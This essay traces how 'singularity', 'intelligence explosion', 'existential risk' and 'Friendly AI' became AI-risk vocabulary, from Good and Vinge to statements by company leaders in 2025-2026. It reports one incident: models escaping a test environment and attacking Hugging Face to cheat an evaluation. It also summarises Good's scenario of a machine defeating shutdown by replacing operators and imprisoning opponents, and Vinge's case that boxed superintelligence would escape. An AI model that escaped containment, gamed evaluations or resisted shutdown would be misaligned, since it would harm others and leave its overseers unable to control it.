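# How "Friendly AI", "existential risk", "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" became the vocabulary of AI risk

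## The separate worries of the 1990s and the people who named them

Much of the vocabulary of AI risk comes from four terms that a small circle of writers coined or revived around 2000. A "singularity" is a predicted break in history caused by technology, usually through the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word in essays of 1983 and 1993. The statistician I. J. Good coined "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for the runaway growth he expected once machines could design better machines than people can. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name "Friendly AI" to AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes, and to the study of how to build it. Nick Bostrom defined an "existential risk", in a paper he circulated in 2001 and published in 2002, as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life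 or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

The fears existed before the terms did. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) credits the English writer Samuel Butler with the first mention of self-improving machines as a cause of human extinction, in 1863. Naming an existing worry may add only convenience, but a name might also bring together people who had never thought they shared a subject, or give the worry associations that the name's author did not intend. Judging these effects requires knowing what the worries were in the 1990s, when someone who feared for the future of humanity usually feared one thing in particular.

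### One danger, one audience

Nuclear war had the oldest and best-organised opposition. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945. Two years later they put the Doomsday Clock on its cover. The editors set its hands closer to midnight the greater they judge the danger to be. In 1957 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk and which did groundwork for several arms treaties. Rotblat and the conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. By then fear of nuclear war was ebbing, and the editors had moved the Clock back in 1991 to 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest it has ever been.

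The worry about environmental collapse had its own books, such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), and its own institutions, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Carson had placed pollution alongside nuclear war as a central problem of the age, but Beard and Bronson record that the *Bulletin* did not formally count climate change in setting its Clock until 2007.

Asteroids were the concern of geologists and astronomers, who took them far more seriously after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs. Arms-control experts dealt with engineered disease, which had its own treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Fear of self-replicating nanotechnology, molecule-sized machines that copy themselves, came largely from the people who most wanted the technology. The American engineer Eric Drexler promoted it through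 the Foresight Institute, founded in 1986. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a book chapter on the institute's site, gives a clear yes to the question of whether well-meaning but fallible people can use nanotechnology safely, but only "an apprehensive maybe" to whether anyone can keep the peace once armies have it. The idea of runaway machines circulated among some computer scientists and many readers of science fiction.

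One phrase did join two of these worries. In the early 1980s several scientists came to suspect that the worst effect of a nuclear war would come from soot. Burning cities would send it into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail around the world. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco called this "nuclear winter". The astronomer Carl Sagan took the idea to a mass-market Sunday magazine before the technical paper had appeared, and Beard and Bronson credit the campaign with helping to bring about a Soviet test moratorium in 1985 and to keep arms negotiations going. Nobody can say how much the phrase itself contributed, because it arrived together with a climate model, a television celebrity and a frightening phase of the Cold War.

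### A survey of extinction without a shared name

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, gathered all of these worries in one book, *The End of the World* (Leslie, 1996). Its publisher, Routledge, advertised it as the first comprehensive survey of the subject. Beard and Bronson give that place to Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes*, published in 1979. Both books came out well before anyone spoke of existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

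Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, reprinted Leslie's list of risks in his 1996 review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later*. The list has seven risks "already well recognised", from nuclear war to disease, and sixteen "often unrecognised", seven natural and nine man-made. "Something-we-know-not-what" appears among both the natural and the man-made risks. A further heading covers risks from philosophy, including pessimism like Schopenhauer's. Computers appear in one line, between nanotechnology and the failure of some other technology, "perhaps just agricultural", on which survival had come to depend.

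That one line covered several different fears. *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), an article in the same weekly, called full-sized computers the main threat of the near future, well ahead of grey goo, or nanomachines that multiply out of control. Leslie gave three reasons: computers help to control nuclear weapons, they run information systems that might break down catastrophically, and people working on AI often expected them to overtake humans within a century. He added that some of those people thought it might be good if computers replaced everybody. A reader worried only about computers replacing humans would have had trouble asking a librarian for more on the subject.

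Leslie labelled the subject as a whole "Doom Soon", by which he meant the imminent extinction of humankind. The label left out futures in which humanity survived in permanent ruin. The word "doom" also came with religious associations. Bracewell began his review with the Bible, medieval comets and cults, and the reviewer in London Review of Books' *Apocalypse not just now* assured readers that Leslie's message did not come from divine revelation. The historian Thomas Moynihan, whose work Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* summarises, explains why the association misleads. A religious apocalypse happens for a reason, and conscious life usually goes on somewhere afterwards, whereas extinction would serve no plan, reveal nothing and leave the rest of the universe to carry on without us.

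His reviewers mostly concentrated on the doomsday argument, which Leslie had taken from the cosmologist Brandon Carter, rather than on the survey. The argument starts from Leslie's figure that roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born is alive now. If humanity dies out soon, you and I have a fairly ordinary place in the sequence of human lives. If it goes on for many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived as early as this. Bayes' rule gives more weight to whichever hypothesis made the observation more probable, here by a factor of a thousand. Before considering the argument, Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at 5 per cent. Applying the factor mechanically would raise that to about 98 per cent, but he wrote 40 per cent in the article and, by Bracewell's account, about 30 in the book. The philosopher Quentin Smith (1998) reports that Leslie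 told him in a private communication that the number is held down because the universe may well be indeterministic.

The London reviewer thought the doomsday argument was an illusion, but also the most interesting thing in the book. Bracewell complained instead that Leslie had declined to combine his separate probabilities into a total, as actuaries routinely do with several causes of death, and concluded that population growth was the risk that deserved attention. One reviewer thus came away with a puzzle about probability and the other with a case for birth control. The lack of a name for the larger subject may not explain this difference, since Leslie himself gave the doomsday argument the most prominence. But Bostrom later observed in *The Future of Humanity* that the future of humanity, which strictly includes what you will eat for breakfast next Thursday, becomes a topic only "by way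 of abstraction". Leslie had done much of that abstraction without giving others a convenient term for the result.

### What social scientists say a name does

The sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, asked why so few injuries lead to a complaint. They described a sequence in which a person first comes to see an experience as an injury (naming), then holds someone responsible (blaming), and finally asks that party for a remedy (claiming). Most injuries drop out early in this sequence. Their example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once the workers stopped regarding breathlessness as part of the job.

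Doctors had been using the word "asbestosis" since the 1920s, so decades can pass between coining a term and getting people to see their situation through it. Felstiner and colleagues also distinguish a grievance from a complaint against no one in particular, such as one about the weather. Leslie's list mixes dangers that are nobody's fault, such as a supernova, with dangers that people could blame on someone, such as a harmful machine built by a laboratory. The scheme fits extinction imperfectly, because it begins with an injury that has already happened and extinction leaves no claimants. Later work also treats the sequence as less fixed. Hammerslev, in *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, drew on 572 articles that use the model and found that institutions, politics, culture and the audiences around a person do much to determine which injuries become disputes.

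In "Social Problems as Collective Behavior" (1971), the American sociologist Herbert Blumer made a broader claim. He argued that a harmful condition becomes a social problem only when a society publicly defines it as one, and that the amount of harm it does will not settle whether that happens. For decades, for example, many people regarded fatal drunk-driving crashes as private tragedies, until campaigners persuaded newspapers and legislators to treat them as a single problem that called for laws and police checks. In Blumer's account, once people have noticed a condition, respectable institutions still have to accept it as a fit matter for discussion, people have to mobilise around it, and officials have to adopt a plan. Many conditions fail at one of these stages, even when their campaigners have good slogans.

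Blumer was concerned with the public, while Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, looked at researchers and the people who fund them. They use "umbrella term" to mean a broad label that covers assorted lines of research and ties them to something society wants. For example, a biologist who studies cells and a doctor who studies frailty can both apply for money for "ageing research" without agreeing on a method, or even on what the problem is.

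Their most detailed example is "nanotechnology", which shows how little a name may do by itself. The word dates from 1974, and Drexler had been promoting it since 1986. Through most of the 1990s it did little to bring researchers together, because the scientists concerned were content to say that they did materials science or chemistry. Then in early 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Other governments joined a funding race, institutes put the word in their titles, and the number of "nano" journals went from 18 in 1998 to 165 launched by 2010. The word spread because people who wanted money and people who had it began to use it with each other. This success led to a fight over who could claim the label. Drexler lost, and mainstream researchers began calling his molecular manufacturing science fiction.

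"Existential risk", like "nanotechnology", has also become a label for earlier work that was not described that way at the time. Accounts of nanotechnology now list the Nobel Prizes of 1986 and 1996 among its milestones, although Rip and Voß point out that the 1986 winners placed their work in surface science. Similarly, Beard and Bronson call Pugwash, founded in 1957, an "existential risk organisation", a term its founders did not have. This is a fair way to write history, but it makes the separate campaigns of the twentieth century look more like one movement than they did to the people in them.

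### The mailing lists and the institute

The people who supplied the new names were mostly transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. They met at the Foresight Institute's gatherings and on internet mailing lists, the best known of which belonged to the Extropians, a group optimistic about progress. A subscriber might read about molecular machines, life extension and thinking computers in a single evening, so the worries already had a common audience, though a tiny one, before they had common names. That audience wanted these technologies to arrive and thought of the dangers as obstacles on the way to a wonderful future.

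In August 1998 a mailing-list subscriber recommended Leslie's book for its "scary" reasoning. Bostrom (1998), in a reply headed *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, called the doomsday argument probably the most important thing to happen in philosophy for a long time, and immensely relevant to transhumanism. Bostrom, a Swede born in 1973, had helped to found the World Transhumanist Association that same year. By the time he was writing about existential risk he was teaching philosophy at Yale, so he could write for both the mailing lists and the journals. In its abstract, *Existential Risks*, the paper that introduced his term, separates relatively well-known threats from others, "including some of the gravest", that have gone almost unrecognised, much as Leslie had sorted his list.

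Yudkowsky had no such position. Born in 1979, he had not attended high school or university and had taught himself what he knew of computing and cognitive science. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996, when he was 17. He started a mailing list for "Singularitarians" in March 1999, and in May 2000 he rushed out a new version of a design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in time for a Foresight gathering. In these years he wanted to bring about superhuman intelligence soon. According to the same timeline, he came to think only between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence, an intellect far above the human level, would not necessarily share human morality.

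On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, taking "Singularity" from Vinge. According to Timelines Wiki, the purpose the institute reported to the American tax authorities for its first years was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

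## "Singularity": one word for three different predictions

By the time Yudkowsky and his co-founders put "Singularity" into the name of their institute, the word had already changed meaning once. Its use for a turning point in human history goes back at least to an obituary of the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and people's way of life were changing faster and faster. The changes seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them.

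Ulam's one sentence on the subject did not mention thinking machines or make clear whether he or von Neumann had chosen the word. Elsewhere in the obituary, he recalled that von Neumann had expected another calamity almost immediately after the Second World War, but he did not connect that fear with the singularity.

### Vinge gives the singularity a cause

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He thought that if people ever made a machine as intelligent as themselves, the world would very soon be different. The creative drive would no longer come from humans, so the result would be in some sense unknowable to them.

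Vernor Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His immediate concern, as a novelist, was that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible. He thought an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for readers to understand the world of the story.

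Ten years later, Vinge (1993) developed the idea into an argument in *Technological Singularity*, a paper he gave at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He described several routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become superhuman through close links with machines, or biologists might improve the brain directly. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

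In this paper Vinge also quoted Ulam's sentence, but to him von Neumann seemed to have had "normal progress" in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. The difference matters for risk because societies can hope to adapt to rapid change or slow it down, but adapting may not be enough if something cleverer than people is setting the pace.

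Vinge thought the outcome could be very bad. Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening, given how differently people treat the animals they have a use for. He did not believe anyone could safely lock up such a mind. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have years of subjective time to plan an escape. Building strict rules into the machine would make it less able than a rival without them, and human competition would favour the rival. He thought a ban would not help either, because the military and economic advantages were so great that it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

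Vinge thought people would still set the initial conditions, much as a small push starts an avalanche, although he admitted that the right push might not be obvious. Much of what Yudkowsky later called "Friendly AI" was an attempt to work out what that push should be. Vinge also described how his prediction might fail. Engineers would find that they could not automate the design of better hardware, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk on that possibility, called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

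### Two metaphors in one word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or stops behaving in an orderly way. The simplest example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and has no value at x = 0. If the speed of progress in year t were proportional to 1/(2050 − t), progress would be ten times as fast in 2049 as in 2040, and its speed would increase without limit as 2050 approached. Someone who understands "singularity" in this sense will expect progress to become infinitely fast at a definite date.

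Strictly speaking, an exponential curve has no singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date. People who say that exponential progress is carrying us towards the singularity are combining two different curves, the exponential and one that becomes infinite on a particular date.

The physicist's singularity suggests instead a limit to what we can predict from a theory. The equations of general relativity give infinite density at the centre of a black hole, which most physicists take as a sign that the theory has stopped working there. Vinge had this sense in mind. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the name fits because "the world afterwards is intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it. A black hole's event horizon would have been a better comparison than its centre, because no light or other signal from behind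 the horizon can reach an outside observer.

Ulam's phrase may have a further meaning. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches neither a finite value nor infinity. For example, e^(1/x) grows without limit as x approaches zero from above, but approaches zero as x does so from below. That would be a good image for a future that could go either way, though Ulam may have meant "essential" in its everyday sense.

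Neither metaphor refers to intelligence, the one thing Vinge thought essential, so the word was easy to separate from his argument. In the dictionary's next quotation after *Omni*, from a 1989 piece in *Analog*, the writer Marc Stiegler explains Singularity as a time when technology will change so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. Stiegler credited the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people, but his meaning was closer to von Neumann's.

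### Yudkowsky separates three schools

By 2007 the confusion was annoying Yudkowsky, whose institute had "Singularity" in its name. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder one. He thought the core claims supported one another but the bolder ones mostly conflicted.

"Accelerating change" was the school of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that change speeds up because technology helps to produce more technology, so people are wrong to expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as they have already lived through. The bold version adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so anyone who plots them can predict fairly precisely when a given invention, including AI, will arrive.

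Vinge's "event horizon" school holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so a world with better brains in it will be stranger than most science fiction. The bold form of the claim is that nobody can predict anything about that world. You would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move, and the same applies to any mind smarter than yours.

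Good and Yudkowsky himself belonged to the "intelligence explosion" school. It holds that because intelligence produces technology, a technology that raises intelligence leads to better technology, which can raise intelligence further. In the bold version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

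Yudkowsky illustrates a conflict between the predictions with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Suppose someone extends this trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. On the event-horizon view, the forecast is unfounded because nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. On the intelligence-explosion view, it greatly underestimates progress, because the trend reflected the speed at which human engineers work and machines will be doing the engineering by then.

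The two remaining schools also conflict. One predicts that minds will improve rapidly until they reach the limits of physics, while Vinge's strong claim is that what lies past the horizon cannot be predicted. Vinge's claim seems the weaker. A chess player who cannot foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still confidently predict that it will beat them. If you know what someone wants, you can know roughly where they will end up without being able to predict the steps they will take.

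### Was the future really unknowable?

Bostrom had asked for a similar separation in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from a group of scientists, novelists and transhumanists. He distinguished very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability, and asked whether the first two without the third would count as a singularity. He thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition. If we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make it turn out well, because we could not tell what effect our efforts would have. He thought the opposite was more likely, because a superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, and people might influence those values by how they built it.

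This was a substantial objection to the word, and it came from someone who would soon name a related worry. The black-hole image makes a danger vivid but also suggests that preparing for it is useless.

Hanson disputed the comparison behind the image, Vinge's claim that posthumans would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot grasp anything abstract, Hanson argued, while humans have language and general concepts and can learn a good deal about minds unlike their own. He expected our view of the future to fade into fog, as it always has, rather than stop at a wall. He also pointed out that Vinge did not act as if he believed in the wall, since Vinge enjoyed thinking about what lay behind it. Vinge's 1993 paper supports this point, since it recommends a way to reach "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world".

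Other contributors doubted the speed. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, thought that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slow human organisations, and predicted a surge instead of a singularity. Another contributor argued mathematically that adding a term for resistance to an equation whose solution goes to infinity can keep the solution finite, and that the real world always has some resistance. A third complained that the word's mathematical associations encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a sudden jump, and hoped it was not too late to rename the idea "the transcendence".

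### Kurzweil's dates and the "Rapture for nerds"

Most people who know of the singularity learned of it from Kurzweil or one of his readers. His book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by around 2029 and that humans would merge with computers by around 2045. Vinge had also given a date, but he wished he could view the event from a thousand years away instead of twenty, while Kurzweil presented it as something to look forward to.

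With its predicted date and its promise that believers may live forever, the Singularity is easy to compare to the Rapture, the moment when many American evangelicals believe Christ will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The comparison was already in circulation before Kurzweil's book. A 1994 joke in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*, also recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, describes an illness whose victims talk excitedly about the Singularity and how pointless it is to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. The phrase that lasted was "the Rapture for nerds", which Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* traces to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. Doctorow and Stross (2006) admitted they had "nicked" their own title from MacLeod.

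MacLeod was being dismissive, but some enthusiasts used such language themselves. In his contribution to Hanson's collection, Yudkowsky gave "the Techno-Rapture" and "Final Dawn" as alternative names for the moment a self-improving AI takes off. He also warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He was 18 or 19 at the time and later abandoned this position. By 2007 he was complaining of a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the word, which he called "Apocalyptism" and gave the slogan "It's geek religion, man." The people who held it knew none of the three arguments and had only heard that some crazy nerds expected something huge.

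The comparison does not weaken Good's reasoning about machines that design machines, whose soundness does not depend on who finds it uplifting. But it does have some force against the event horizon, because if nobody can know anything about what lies beyond it, nobody can correct a person who predicts immortality and bliss there. The Los Angeles Review of Books makes this point about fiction, where behind Vinge's opaque wall "each vision becomes as good as any other". The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, another transhumanist of the mailing-list years, had made a similar point about discussions of the singularity. He said they ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything after it, just as religious discussions end with an appeal to the will of God.

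### The institute drops the word

The Singularity Institute, which had done the most to link the word "Singularity" to the dangers of AI, dropped it from its name in January 2013 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In December 2012 it had sold the Singularity Summit, a conference it had run for several years, to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations.

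The institute said in its announcement that its staff and supporters had positive associations with the old name. But in its market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They advised a very general name, because an organisation's activities can change. The institute gave the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as examples. Some people would object that "MIRI" did not express what the institute did, but according to the research this was "a feature, not a bug".

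The immediate cause of the name change was a commercial agreement. The announcement does not mention the Rapture or religion, so it does not support reading the change as a retreat from ridicule. The institute had also passed its rationality training to a separate organisation and now wanted to concentrate on technical research. It could have picked another striking word, but it chose an uncontroversial name because it wanted to attract researchers, who would have had to take a side before reading anything if the name contained a prediction.

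### The word returns in the mouths of company leaders

In 2013, "singularity" was a liability for an organisation trying to win over academics. Twelve years later, Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, used the word in the title of an essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). It began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but what followed was surprisingly calm. Altman wrote, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

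Altman's essay draws on all three of Yudkowsky's schools. The event horizon comes from Vinge. Altman's remark that AI tools already help researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", belongs to the intelligence explosion school. But the essay's overall view of progress follows Kurzweil. Altman describes "one smooth curve" that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". That is a fair description of an exponential, but it is equally true at every point on the curve, including 1925, so the curve alone gives no reason to think that humanity crossed a horizon in 2025.

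Critics of Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* objected more to the word "gentle" than to "singularity". The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) read the essay as saying AI was "all upside", and likened Altman's pronouncements to a teenager's first science-fiction novel. The "all upside" reading is a little unfair, since Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and put solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act on what people really want) ahead of making superintelligence widely available.

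During 2026 other company leaders took up the word but disagreed about how far into the singularity we were. In January Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, said on Diamandis's podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". He called it a point of no return, similar to an event horizon (LaPresse, 2026). A few weeks later he described a social network for AI agents as the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). In May Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's annual developer conference by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity", a line he had debated with colleagues beforehand. He said afterwards that by his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in", so in his usage it no longer predicts anything (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis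 on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*).

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Days later, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Whether the break-in supported him depended on the definition. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, and breaking into another company is not self-improvement. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping control was one part of the singularity, but that the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, which "didn't happen at all". Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed a third definition to Kurzweil, in which progress becomes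 impossible to predict after the singularity. Yudkowsky's essay had assigned that view to Vinge and put Kurzweil among the forecasters.

A shared definition would not have settled everything. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who agreed on the test but reached different verdicts. Outsiders can, however, partly check whether AI is improving itself. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computers, although AI was automating more of the work in between. It also noted that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", which is a weaker claim than "singularity" and fits the usual graphs better.

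MacLeod's joke was about hobbyists with odd beliefs, but the religious comparison has since returned as a charge that the belief serves the believers' interests. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present a God-like AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep everyone safe from it. Electrek (2026) made a similar complaint about Musk, who had forecast human-level AI by 2025, moved the date to 2026, and then declared 2026 "the year of the Singularity" while Tesla's sales were falling. A financial motive does not make a prediction false, and AI had advanced a great deal by then. But because "singularity" has no agreed threshold, it is hard to show that such a claim is wrong.

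Altman's own use of the word has shifted. He said that humanity was past the event horizon in June 2025 and in the singularity in July 2026, but on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 he said it was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported the next day that he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that he now wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. He also said that governments would need to cap how far AI may outstrip human intelligence, so that people could still "make good predictions about the future". Vinge had chosen the word "singularity" because people would lose that ability, and he thought that competition would defeat any attempt to stop it from happening.

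## "Intelligence explosion": Good's phrase and its revival

Unlike "singularity", the phrase "intelligence explosion" summarizes the argument behind it, which is that growth in intelligence makes intelligence grow faster. Good had most of that argument several years before he settled on the phrase. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote under his forum name while running the Singularity Institute, collects early versions of it. It quotes 1949 lectures in which von Neumann described a critical level of complexity for self-operating machines (automata). A machine below that level could build only simpler machines, but above it each machine might build others more complex than itself, and the process could "become explosive". Ten years later Good wrote that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would clearly occur. He thought it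 might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

### From a small lizard to the last invention

Good had been Alan Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, and had talked with him there about intelligent machines. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how people might build one. Good thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The equivalent of a human baby would then probably cost many times as much, and the equivalent of the baby Newton a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how its own parts worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage Good expected "an explosive development in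 science". He explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

The essay is cheerful. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He expected the machines to put people out of work and then to suggest what to do about it. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the machines might hold a summit conference and decide to merge into a single machine, which he called "a possible route to world government". He also considered some obstacles. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but people could let it enlarge itself instead. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, in which case the hope of explosive progress would rest on specially bred human geniuses. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

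*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens more solemnly: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The phrase "intelligence explosion" therefore entered print in an argument for building such a machine to save humanity. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book about the dangers of AI, connects Good's opening sentence with the Cold War. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he writes that Good believed people faced so many complicated dangers, including the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could save them.

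Good made the argument in one paragraph. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

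Good assumed here that someone could build the first machine, and would then let it work on a successor and supply the materials. He also compared the machine with individuals ("any man"), although teams already designed computers in 1965 and whole industries do so today. A machine could be a better designer than any single engineer and still be worse than all of them working together.

Good's proviso about docility is odd because people would have to ask the machine how to control it and believe the answer. It would therefore need to be docile before anyone knew how to make it docile. "Last invention" can also mean an invention that ends humanity, and Barrat used that meaning for the title of his book, *Our Final Invention*.

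Barrat complains that people who quote the paragraph usually leave out the proviso and the opening sentence about survival. He is right about some prominent cases, including MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which stops at "need ever make" even though MIRI existed to work on the problem that the omitted words describe. The shortened version makes Good sound like a neutral forecaster, but in the full paper he urged people to build the machine soon and mentioned, almost in passing, that it should be obedient.

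Good later changed his mind. In 1998 a computing society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a short biography. Writing in the third person, he said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it from Good's former assistant after Good died in 2009.

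### A good name that few people used

Good's idea had a vivid name, which Leslie's survey lacked, as well as a definite argument and an eminent author. Yet in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) judged that Good's article was "largely unappreciated at the time". He added that most of the later discussion took place outside universities, and suggested that its speculative flavour put academics off. Readers looking for a warning about the future may also have overlooked the article because most of it concerned a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning. Good included the theory because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

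Good tried again in a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes. He proposed an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine, and hoped that its implications and safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. He also explained why switching off the power might fail. The machine could recommend well-paid operators who were near retirement and would not worry about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents mocked as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned. The paper was briefly famous because Good had let slip details of his secret wartime work with Turing, but his proposal for an association came to nothing. In 1974 the writer Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's line about survival, but added that the machine might instead "take over and render the human race redundant".

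Other people reached the same argument independently, or thought they had. Chalmers, in a second article called *The Singularity*, recalls believing as a graduate student in the early 1990s that he had invented it. He now thinks he had probably absorbed it from others, perhaps from a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He learned the word "singularity" from Yudkowsky's website in 1997. So the idea could spread without Good's phrase, and for almost thirty years few people took up the idea because of it. By the 1990s the idea had an audience on the transhumanist mailing lists.

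In 1993 Vinge quoted Good's paragraph to that audience, including its proviso. He credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway" but said Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, because, Vinge argued, such a machine would not be humanity's tool. The criticism fits the 1965 paragraph but overlooks Good's other writing, which had mentioned extermination in 1959 and the imprisonment of "Ludditeniks" in 1970. Vinge's own word, "singularity", then became the name for Good's idea as well as his own.

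The Singularity Institute's researchers eventually returned to Good's phrase. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says that Good called the process an intelligence explosion and that "later authors" called it the singularity. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon used the older name in the title of their survey, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, because "singularity" had come to imply claims they were not willing to defend. Chalmers kept "singularity" in his title but defined its core sense as Good's explosion.

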